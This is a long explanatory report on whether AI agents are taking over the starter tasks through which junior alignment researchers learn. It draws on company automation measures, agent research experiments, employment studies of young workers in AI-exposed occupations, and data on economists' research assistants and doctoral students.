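Anthropic describes a typical career at the company as a series of increasingly broad assignments. A new employee fixes a button that someone else has identified as broken. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. Anthropic says that Claude can now handle the middle kind of assignment. On the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's records, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude.

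In September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. Human interns do such tasks partly to learn, but OpenAI's definition covers only the output. S, the senior's time without the junior, also depends only on the output.

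By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A senior researcher who gives such a task to an agent may therefore spend more than the hour assumed in the earlier invented example, which would slightly strengthen the case for giving the task to a junior.

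Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index, later the same month. The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, roughly as a capable newcomer would do a starter task for a senior researcher. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI was at least a close collaborator in more than 90% of the work. None of the areas measured had reached AL5.

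Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The low starting figure is consistent with Papailiopoulos already handing over his first looks in February, because small exploratory runs could go to agents early and still make up very little of a large company's work.

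The index covers all of Anthropic's AI research, and reporting on it gives no separate figure for alignment. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. This could mean that safety researchers rely on agents more than their colleagues do. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this use of computing power as safety monitoring, in which case the figures are weak evidence of how researchers divide their work.

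The best evidence from alignment research itself is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment, and employers in 2024 wanted Iterators to run many experiments against a known target in the same way.

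Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation, the part of research taste that starter tasks trained best. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work so far, and had another Claude compare each model's suggestion with what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%.

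### Open research questions without a score

Agents do much worse when their attempts can't be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the research questions of two human-written papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One paper, with two authors from the UK AI Security Institute, was close to alignment research and studied the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other sought a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. For each question, the agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, GPUs and web access. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

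The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. The research team intervened only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

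The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents discarded those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers raised later, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half of its credit for model use. A second attempt at the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems, though that agent found a suitable real-world dataset.

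Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews and the available logs so that others can check their interpretation. The scores were low enough that a mild bias probably didn't decide the outcome, but the team has not yet tested the stronger models released since.

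Few newcomers start with an open question like these two. The agents finished most of the work a senior researcher would have given a newcomer on such a project, but did badly at the judgments she would have made herself. The table summarises this and the companies' evidence on the six starter tasks.

| Starter task | What agents have done | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a paper | Went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later on CORE-Bench, a test of rerunning published studies (Anthropic) | The test supplies the original code and data, so it does not cover the choices involved in moving a method to a new model |
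| Running baselines | Tested a rival method with the same training budget, which overturned the personas paper's main claim (Kirgis and colleagues) | In the other project, the agent relied on its own versions of existing methods instead of the released code |
| Building a dataset | Assembled the data for both projects | Reviewers objected to small, hand-picked or synthetic examples |
| Writing an evaluation | Devised measures of a model's traits for the personas project | A reviewer called one measure weak and possibly circular |
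| Debugging training code | Traced a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs to one setting, in about two hours (Anthropic) | Longer tasks often still need a person to step in (OpenAI) |
| Plotting results | Built data visualisations for Anthropic's alignment and safety team (Anthropic) | The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15 |

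Agents do best where failure is obvious, as when code crashes or a number doesn't match the expected value. They do worst at building datasets and writing evaluations, where an experiment can run without an error message despite a bad choice. On current evidence, these two tasks still need a person who can already recognise a circular measure or an unrepresentative set of examples, so a senior researcher pressed for time has a reason to do them herself.

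## Employment data on young workers in AI-exposed occupations

When seniors have less routine work to hand out, employers have less reason to hire beginners. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect this in AI safety, but they described plans rather than hiring records. Economists have studied hiring in other occupations, including software development, which resembles much of a junior alignment researcher's work. The study that started most of the debate uses payroll records.

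### How the Stanford study works

Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in August 2025, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, that employment was falling among young Americans in the occupations where AI can do the most. Their data come from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with about 26 million American workers. They have revised the study twice, and the latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), released in August 2026, follows employment from January 2021 to June 2026.

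The study uses a balanced panel, meaning it includes only firms that appear in ADP's records in every month of that period. Without this restriction, a large company's switch to ADP would look like a burst of hiring. The panel contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and in the November 2025 version of the study it included at least 250,000 people aged 22 to 25. The standard US household survey reaches about 50,000 employed people a month across all ages, too few to follow 22-year-olds in particular occupations.

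The researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, mainly using ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. For each task on an official list of the tasks in each job, GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half. Tasks that would also need extra software count half as much. The researchers sort the occupations into five groups by exposure. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners and warehouse labourers. The ratings describe what AI could speed up, regardless of whether a given firm uses it.

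Finally, they split workers by age, from 22–25 up to 50 and over, and compare how employment has changed in each age group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### From 13% to 19%

The study's headline figure has risen with each version, but the researchers changed the method between the second and the third.

| Version | Data up to | Gap for ages 22–25 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
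| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression with firm controls |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression with firm controls |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Plain comparison of growth |
| August 2026 method on the older data | July 2025 | 15% | Plain comparison of growth |

The regressions control for anything that affects a whole firm in a given month, so only a difference between more and less exposed young workers at the same firm counts as evidence about AI. A bank-wide hiring freeze, for example, does not count. The 19% figure has no such controls and compares young workers in the two most exposed groups of occupations with those in the other three. By that measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, more slowly than the three headlines suggest.

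The 19% is the shortfall in young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had begun with 1,000 young workers, the exposed group would have had 890 by June 2026 and the other 1,100, and 890 / 1,100 is about 0.81, a shortfall of 19%. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 are jobs that used to exist and 100 are growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of junior jobs have disappeared.

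Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the panel fell by about 2%, because the exposed occupations, which employed about 57% of this age group in 2022, lost more of these workers than the other occupations gained. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6% in the panel and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

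Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the plain comparison because it needs no modelling choices, which is a good reason. But their regression estimates also became less stable after they improved how they match job titles to occupations. The estimates with firm controls still pointed towards a decline for young exposed workers, but their precision varied with the sample. The earlier estimates of 13% and 16% deserve less confidence than they seemed to at the time.

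### Fewer hires, and mostly where AI replaces tasks

A group of workers can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. The researchers found that departures fell after 2022 for young workers in every kind of occupation, and fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Layoffs caused by AI would have raised departures in the most exposed occupations. Instead, hiring of young workers into exposed occupations fell after 2022 relative to hiring into less exposed ones.

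The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic's index sorts conversations with Claude by related occupation and kind of use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the whole task or keeps feeding back results until the task works. An example of feeding back results is a user pasting in successive error messages from a Python script, which is very close to debugging training code. Conversations count as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check their work.

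Young workers' employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automation. The gap was about 4% for ages 26–30 and close to zero for people over 40. Complementary use had no clear link with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among people in their forties. An experienced researcher who gives a whole experiment to an agent would presumably count as automating, so on this measure the closest comparison for alignment research is the occupations where young workers fared worst.

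Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge. This fits the models of Ide and of Garicano and Rayo. As a rough test, they scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this link remained significant with the same control.

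### The researchers' own doubts

The occupations most exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, such as employing more graduates, paying more and allowing more work from home. To see how much these differences matter, the researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while holding other characteristics constant. The figures below cover workers aged 22–25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

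| Characteristic held constant | Employment change in most exposed fifth, relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of work from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Controlling for education halves the estimate from −18 to −9, and it is unclear which figure is more accurate. If graduates' jobs suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, −9 is closer to the truth. But if AI is good at what universities teach, the control removes part of AI's effect, and −18 is the better figure. Among occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall and AI exposure made only a small difference. Alignment research would fall into this group, so exposure ratings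 are a poor guide to employment in the jobs most like it.

Another reason for doubt is that the most exposed occupations can move a long way for reasons unrelated to AI. They boomed relative to the others early in the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 points above their 2018–2019 position. They have since fallen by about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the boom and 17 took them below where they started. The boom had worn off by about November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so it cannot by itself explain a decline that continued until mid-2026.

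National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in ADP's data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a gap that could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed occupations did better than others in the survey. Part of the difference between the sources comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Because of the sector differences, the ADP figures are probably more reliable for alignment researchers at AI companies than for those at universities.

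Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results early, descriptive indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they write that no single study, including their own, settles the question.

### Other studies, other answers

Hosseini and Lichtinger reached a similar conclusion to the payroll study's by comparing employers instead of occupations. Their work, summarised in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026), uses American résumés and job advertisements, and counts firms as adopters of generative AI if they advertised for people to integrate it into their business. Junior employment fell at these firms because they hired more slowly, not because juniors left or were promoted sooner. This method doesn't depend on anyone's rating of what AI could do in each occupation.

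Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys about AI use to official employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after the release of ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in their November version that the finding also held for entry-level workers. Denmark has different labour laws and customs from the United States, and the results stop around the end of 2024, before coding agents came into wide use. But Humlum and Vestergaard measured whether people used AI, which the American payroll study does not.

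Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation. They assembled 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to juniors is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, Fortune (2026) reports. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. The rankings for AI and for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

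Lambert and Schindler first tested exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately. In each case, moving from an occupation well below average in exposure to one well above it (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. They also found that firms that had actually offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

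Remote work is a plausible cause of the relative decline in junior hiring because it affects the quantities used in the rule for handing out a task. It raises the hours a senior spends on supervision and slows the junior's learning. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. The same article proposes that remote work and AI may be connected causes, with remote work splitting junior jobs into separate written tasks that AI could later take over.

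Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with the ADP data, following Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, but AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and a seniority label for each role, whereas the replication used payroll records and age. Neither side can show that its data are the better guide, and Lambert and Schindler do not rule out a strong effect of AI. The European Central Bank has also concluded that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute weak youth employment to either cause, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

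Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates relative to others, according to the review of evidence in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). This need not contradict the payroll study, because unemployment can stay flat while fewer graduates enter a profession. A graduate who hoped to write software and now manages a shop is not unemployed, but has still missed out on the entry-level job and whatever it would have taught.

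### Firms that adopted a coding assistant

Much of this disagreement exists because few researchers can observe which firms use AI and when they started. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, had this data for GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. They followed 5,414 large firms that employ 38% of American programmers.

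Raymond and Dillon relied on the dates of contract reviews rather than comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't, because early buyers were already hiring more people before the product existed. All the firms already used GitHub to store their code, and each reviewed its contract on a schedule fixed before Copilot's launch in January 2023. A review brings together the lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff who have to approve new software, so a firm with an early review date was likely to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

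A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms that had not yet been reviewed, and their monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower. Because the review led only a minority of firms to adopt, the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 29% fewer technical workers, or about 39 a quarter instead of 55. Two checks support attributing the decline to Copilot. Reviews before its launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff.

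The drop affected beginners in jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Firms hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers. They hired as many experienced engineers as before but became more selective, and the new experienced hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Departures did not rise, which again matches the payroll study. Experiments usually find that AI speeds up novices more than experts, yet firms cut back on hiring novices. The rule for handing out a task is consistent with this, since it doesn't count the junior's own hours.

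This is the strongest evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring, and it comes from work that involves a lot of coding. But the firms are large, and juniors they turned away may have found work at smaller ones. Total technical headcount did not measurably change in the first year. Raymond and Dillon also estimate that trends affecting whole occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, so AI is one cause among several. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though Microsoft would not obviously want to find that its product reduces junior hiring. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents that run entire experiments take over far more of a starter task, so their effect on hiring may be larger, but nobody has yet measured it as carefully.

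### What managers would give to AI

Hiring records don't show which tasks firms had in mind. Rost and Stephany examined this in a survey experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing, information technology and business services, between June and August 2026. Each manager imagined that their firm needed extra capacity for entry-level work over the long term. About half, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The others read that it required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as interpreting information or handling a difficult customer. All the managers then rated, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), how likely their firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee.

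For standardised work, the average answer was 3.2, slightly above the middle of the scale. For complex work it was 0.54 points lower, slightly below the middle, after the researchers adjusted for differences between firms and managers. Many managers were still open to using AI for complex work. Managers rated the importance of human checks on AI output at 4.3 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work.

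Before reading the scenario, most of the managers had said they expected AI to leave their hiring unchanged over the next two years. But 31% expected to hire fewer entry-level employees, and only 6% expected to hire more. The gap was smaller for experienced employees, with 25% expecting to hire fewer and 10% expecting to hire more.

The managers were answering about an imagined case, with no wages, applicants or budgets to consider. Still, the result fits how starter tasks have changed. Reproducing a paper from published code or running a standard baseline is closer to the standardised scenario, while building a dataset or designing an evaluation is closer to the complex one. The result doesn't show that juniors will get the harder tasks, because the managers chose only between AI and a new employee, and a senior researcher can also do the work.

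### How far the figures apply to alignment research

The payroll study's lists of the 50 largest occupations in each exposure group include software developers, computer programmers and chemists, but not computer and information research scientists, the official category closest to alignment research. Its nearest case study covers all computer occupations together. For software developers alone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in November 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Even if the study reported research scientists separately, alignment researchers would be a tiny fraction of them.

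Many alignment newcomers would not appear in the panel. Because it is balanced, it leaves out any employer founded after January 2021, including a good part of the field, and very few of the panel's firms have fewer than ten employees. The study counts only full-time employees with earnings, and fellows who live on stipends are often not employees. Age is also a poor stand-in for inexperience, because newcomers with doctorates are usually past 25. For workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only about 5 points and could be due to chance.

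Much alignment work also depends on a small number of funders, whereas a software firm hires according to what it expects to sell. If one funder doubles a fellowship programme or stops supporting it, the number of junior researchers changes for reasons unrelated to AI or remote work. The field is so small that such a decision could easily hide an effect of the size that Raymond and Dillon found. If remote work explains much of the fall in young workers' employment, as Lambert and Schindler think, programmes that bring fellows and mentors into one office should be partly protected.

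Junior hiring in software may still affect alignment research indirectly. MATS looked for applicants who already had most of the skills they needed, and a first job as a software engineer is one place to learn to debug other people's code and work in a large codebase. If large firms hire 40% fewer junior engineers, some people will reach the field with less of that practice. Others may apply to fellowships because the software job they wanted no longer exists. Either effect would change who applies to a programme before it changed the number of places the programme offers.

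Even a perfect count of junior alignment researchers would not show whether their starter tasks have disappeared. Suppose a team employs two juniors in both 2023 and 2026. In 2023 they spend three days a week reproducing results and fixing training code. In 2026 agents do that work, and the juniors spend those days reading summaries of it. Payroll records would show no change. Now suppose another team loses a grant and goes from two juniors to one, who still spends three days a week on starter tasks. Its junior headcount has halved, but the remaining junior learns as much from the work as before.

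Rost and Stephany call one version of the first case seniorisation, where employers keep entry-level jobs but fill them with work that more experienced people used to do. They cite a study by Westby and colleagues, which found that advertisements for junior software jobs became scarcer after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining ones required more experience and stronger problem-solving. A junior who gets one of these jobs counts as employed in every dataset described here, but whether they learn to tell an ordinary AUROC from a suspicious one depends on the work they do.

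## Evidence from research assistants and doctoral students

Payroll records show whether a firm employs juniors, but not which projects they work on. Economists often provide this information in their working papers, the drafts they usually circulate before journal publication, by thanking the research assistants who cleaned the data or wrote the code. Much of that work resembles starter tasks.

### Counting assistants in acknowledgements

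Fourie, whose model of research assistance links assistants' hours to the number of analyses in a study, also collected 56,585 economics working papers issued between January 2015 and October 2026. They come from 24 series, 23 of them run by institutions such as the World Bank, several central banks and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The other is the economics section of an open preprint server. For each paper, he recorded how many research assistants the authors thanked by name, excluding AI tools thanked as assistants, and whether the authors stated that they had used generative AI.

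Fourie compared papers by the same economist because a well-funded economist may have both more assistants and more AI tools, and because some economists thank everyone while others thank nobody. The main comparison covers 7,242 papers that 4,603 economists issued from January 2023 onwards. Of these papers, 468 disclose AI use. The comparison also controls for each paper's field, series and quarter of release.

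Economists named 0.548 more research assistants on papers that disclosed AI use than on their other papers, a difference of about two-thirds of the 0.83 average for papers without a disclosure. The disclosing papers were about five pages longer, and roughly 70% of the extra length was in the appendices, where economists put additional checks.

The difference came entirely from papers whose authors had used AI for research operations such as coding, data work or analysis, which made up about four in five disclosures. On those papers, economists named 0.679 more assistants. They named no more than usual when AI had helped only with the writing, though there were just 68 such papers.

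In the institutional series as a whole, the share of papers crediting at least one assistant stayed between 27% and 32% in every half-year from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. Across all 24 series, the share crediting an assistant fell from 28% to 21%. This fall is due to the growth of the preprint server, whose authors rarely credit anyone, from 13% to 42% of the papers, so it isn't evidence that AI is replacing assistants.

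Fourie's own paper differs from the average he reports. He thanks five economists for their feedback and discloses that he used three AI models to draft, edit and check the work, but he names no research assistant.

### Why cheaper analysis can lead to more names

Fourie explains the extra names with his model of wider studies, in which a team with n authors chooses the number of analyses, x, to maximise

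B × log(1 + x) − c × x − j × x² / (2n)

where B sets how much the team gains from a wider study, c is the cost of carrying out one analysis, and j is the cost of the judgment needed to interpret the results. He also subtracts coordination and writing costs, which do not change the best x for a given set of authors. The team adds analyses until the gain from one more equals its cost:

B / (1 + x) = c + (j / n) × x

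AI can widen a study and still reduce the assistant's work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that carrying out an analysis uses only the assistant's time, that everything is measured in assistant hours, and that B is 22 and j / n is 0.1. If an analysis takes 4 hours, the team runs 4 of them, because both sides of the equation then equal 4.4, and the assistant works 16 hours. If AI cuts the time to 1 hour, the team runs 10 analyses and the assistant works 10 hours.

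If judgment took no time, the team would go from 4.5 analyses to 21, and the assistant's hours would rise from 18 to 21. So in this example, the assistant loses hours because the authors cannot interpret enough extra results to keep the assistant busy.

The number of people thanked in a paper's acknowledgements can rise even when research assistants' hours fall, because a wider study may need a second dataset and someone who knows it. In the model, help with writing does not have this effect, because polishing a finished study does not change which analyses the team runs.

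### How far to trust the comparison

Disclosure is voluntary, so the papers without a disclosure include some whose authors used AI and did not mention it. Authors who carefully report their AI use may also be more careful to thank every helper. The papers that disclosed AI use only for writing are evidence against this explanation, since their authors thanked no more assistants than usual. A harder problem is that an ambitious project may lead an economist both to use AI and to hire more people. Comparing papers by the same economist does not rule this out, and Fourie does not claim that AI caused the difference.

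He repeated the comparison in several ways, and the difference shrank in most of them.

| Version of the comparison | Extra named assistants on disclosing papers |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.55 |
| Allowing for the length of the acknowledgements | 0.47 |
| Leaving out the NBER series | 0.44 |
| Giving each series equal weight | 0.36 |
| Leaving out papers with more than eight assistants | 0.32 |
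| Only papers whose version date he could confirm independently | 0.33, but could be due to chance |

The main result also rests on limited evidence, because papers that disclose AI use cluster in a few series and provide only as much information as about three equally informative series would. Fourie used language models to find and classify the disclosures, and no human has independently validated the labels. The steady 27–32% share does not depend on those labels, so it is stronger evidence that economists have kept crediting assistants.

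But a credit doesn't show how long anyone worked. Fourie gives the example of an assistant who spends one year on a single paper and the next year does shorter tasks for three, which triples the credits although it is still one person with one job. He therefore added up each economist's papers by year. Credits per paper averaged 0.98 in 2022, 0.89 in 2023 and 1.11 in 2025. Acknowledgements give names without affiliations, so he could only calculate a range for the number of different people credited, which was between 1.27 and 1.43 per economist in 2025.

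The lag between research and publication is another reason for caution. Many working papers issued in 2026 probably rest on work that assistants did in 2024 or 2025, before agents could run long tasks. If agents have since taken over much of that work, the acknowledgements may not show it for another year or two.

### The same credit for different work

Research assistance is one of the main ways economists train. Novices clean data and write code in exchange for supervision and recommendation letters that help them get into doctoral programmes. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models this exchange as a market for "hope labor", in which AI can both take over assistants' tasks and help assistants do them. Doctoral programmes have a limited number of places, so admission depends on how an applicant's output ranks against that of other applicants. An assistant whose output doubles with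 AI gains no advantage if everyone else's doubles too. The same is presumably true of alignment fellows competing for a few jobs.

Fourie argues that because the share of credited assistants has held steady, the question is now what juniors do rather than how many there are. He describes two projects that could have identical acknowledgements. On one, the assistant links archival sources and runs extra estimations that became worth doing only once computing costs fell. On the other, the assistant checks scripts that a model wrote and audits numbers produced by the senior author's prompts. Building an analysis from raw files teaches a novice to notice strange data and flaws in a study's design, while checking a model's polished output may teach verification without that foundation.

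The distinction also affects whether training an assistant is worthwhile for the senior author. In Garicano and Rayo's model, an apprenticeship lasts only while the novice's work is worth enough to the expert. An assistant who finds and links a new archive saves the senior author that work, but one who only checks output saves the author less, particularly if the author then checks it again. Acknowledgements cannot show which kind of work is more common, so Fourie suggests linking research groups' project logs to records of their assistants' time and tasks.

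### Economists who never had an assistant

Fourie, Jiang and Wang (2026) compared different economists rather than papers by the same economist. They found that AI narrowed the gap in output between researchers with and without research assistants, and raised the top-journal publication share of those without. This suggests that AI can substitute for an assistant, while Fourie's own results suggest that assistants and AI go together.

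Both can be true because the two studies look at different choices. Suppose that before AI, an economist with an assistant ran 4 analyses per paper and one without ran 1. With AI, the first runs 10 and the second runs 5. The gap has narrowed from four times as many analyses to twice as many, but the first economist has also widened the study, perhaps enough to bring in a second assistant. Nobody in this example has lost a job, because the economist working alone had no assistant to replace.

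Fourie's data contain a small sign of the same substitution. Among single-author papers, 10.5% of those without a named assistant disclosed AI use, compared with 6.1% of those with one. The comparison is unadjusted, and differences between series may explain some of the gap, since authors on the preprint server disclose AI use more often and credit fewer assistants.

Neither study would detect jobs that were never created. An economist who wins a first grant might once have used it to hire an assistant, but may now see less reason to. That economist's papers would show no assistant before or after, even though a student had missed a chance to learn. The steady institutional share suggests that this has not yet happened on a large scale.

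### Which tasks doctoral students will give to AI

Doctoral students are at a similar career stage to many alignment fellows, and they often decide for themselves which parts of a project to give to AI. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed survey answers from 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering, medicine and health. *Nature*'s publisher ran the survey in May and June 2025. The students, from 107 countries, rated how comfortable they were with using AI for five research tasks.

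| Research task | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |

The other students were neutral or did not know. The fewest students were comfortable when the task was collecting and analysing data, which covers much of what starter tasks involve.

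Angelini and Lyrvall then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found that four groups fitted the data best. The largest group, which they call "division of labour", contains 44% of students and accepts AI for reading the literature but is less comfortable with it for other tasks. Another 34% are uncomfortable with AI for nearly everything, 16% are comfortable with it for nearly everything, and 7% mostly answered that they did not know.

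The largest group's boundary is less firm than its name suggests. Students in this group had a 40% chance of being uncomfortable with AI for data work and a 33% chance of being comfortable. They were about equally likely to be comfortable or uncomfortable with AI for designing experiments. Many were neutral, so better tools or a supervisor's encouragement could probably change their minds.

Angelini and Lyrvall note that doctoral research tasks both produce results and train the student, and that AI can support a student's reasoning or replace it. They found no evidence that attitudes differed between students in their first two years and later students. But the survey measured how comfortable students were with using AI, not how much they learned. A student may be uncomfortable because the tool makes mistakes, because using it feels like cheating, or because they want the practice. Participants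 chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral students in general. They also answered before agents could run whole projects, when using AI to analyse data often meant asking a chatbot for code.

Despite their discomfort, 53% said they used AI daily or weekly in their research. A student who is reluctant to use AI can also lose a task if a supervisor does it with AI instead of assigning it. An academic at the University of Melbourne estimated that six weeks of work with AI had replaced about a year of a student's work, but without the learning the student would have gained. This is one person's estimate, and the two periods are not quite comparable because a student's year normally includes a good deal of time spent learning. That learning time is lost when a supervisor does the project with AI.

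### How an alignment team differs from an economist with assistants

Senior alignment researchers, like economists with grants, delegate work such as cleaning data, writing code and running extra checks. Alignment papers also tend to be more convincing when their experiments cover more cases. Kumar's study of lie-detecting probes used four sizes of one model, and adding other model families would be natural if running them took little effort. If Fourie's explanation holds in alignment research, agents could increase the number of experiments per paper enough to keep newcomers busy.

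This is less likely in alignment research. When an economist widens a study, some of the new work needs a person, such as visiting an archive or applying for access to confidential records. An alignment researcher works mostly with code, text and models that an agent can reach from a terminal, so an agent can do more of the extra experiments as well as the original ones.

Computing costs also differ. Running extra estimations on a dataset usually costs little, but training or testing large models can be expensive even when it takes nobody's time. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of computing in the experiment on weak supervision. That expense is part of c in Fourie's equation, so c can stay high after labour has become almost free. The study then widens less, and the newcomer's share of the work can shrink without much new work to replace it.

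Fourie's method would also be hard to apply to alignment research. Economists thank assistants in a footnote, but junior alignment researchers are usually listed as authors, so a list of names does not show who ran the experiments and who supervised them. Some papers describe each author's contribution, which would help, but "ran the experiments" could mean writing the code by hand or starting an agent and reading its summary.

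An alignment team that runs many more experiments still needs someone to decide which results to believe. In the invented example above, the assistant's hours were cut because the authors had limited capacity for judgment. A senior researcher could ease that limit by letting a newcomer interpret some results, but she would first have to trust the newcomer's judgment, and newcomers used to develop that judgment partly through starter tasks.

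## Experiments on whether people learn when AI does the work

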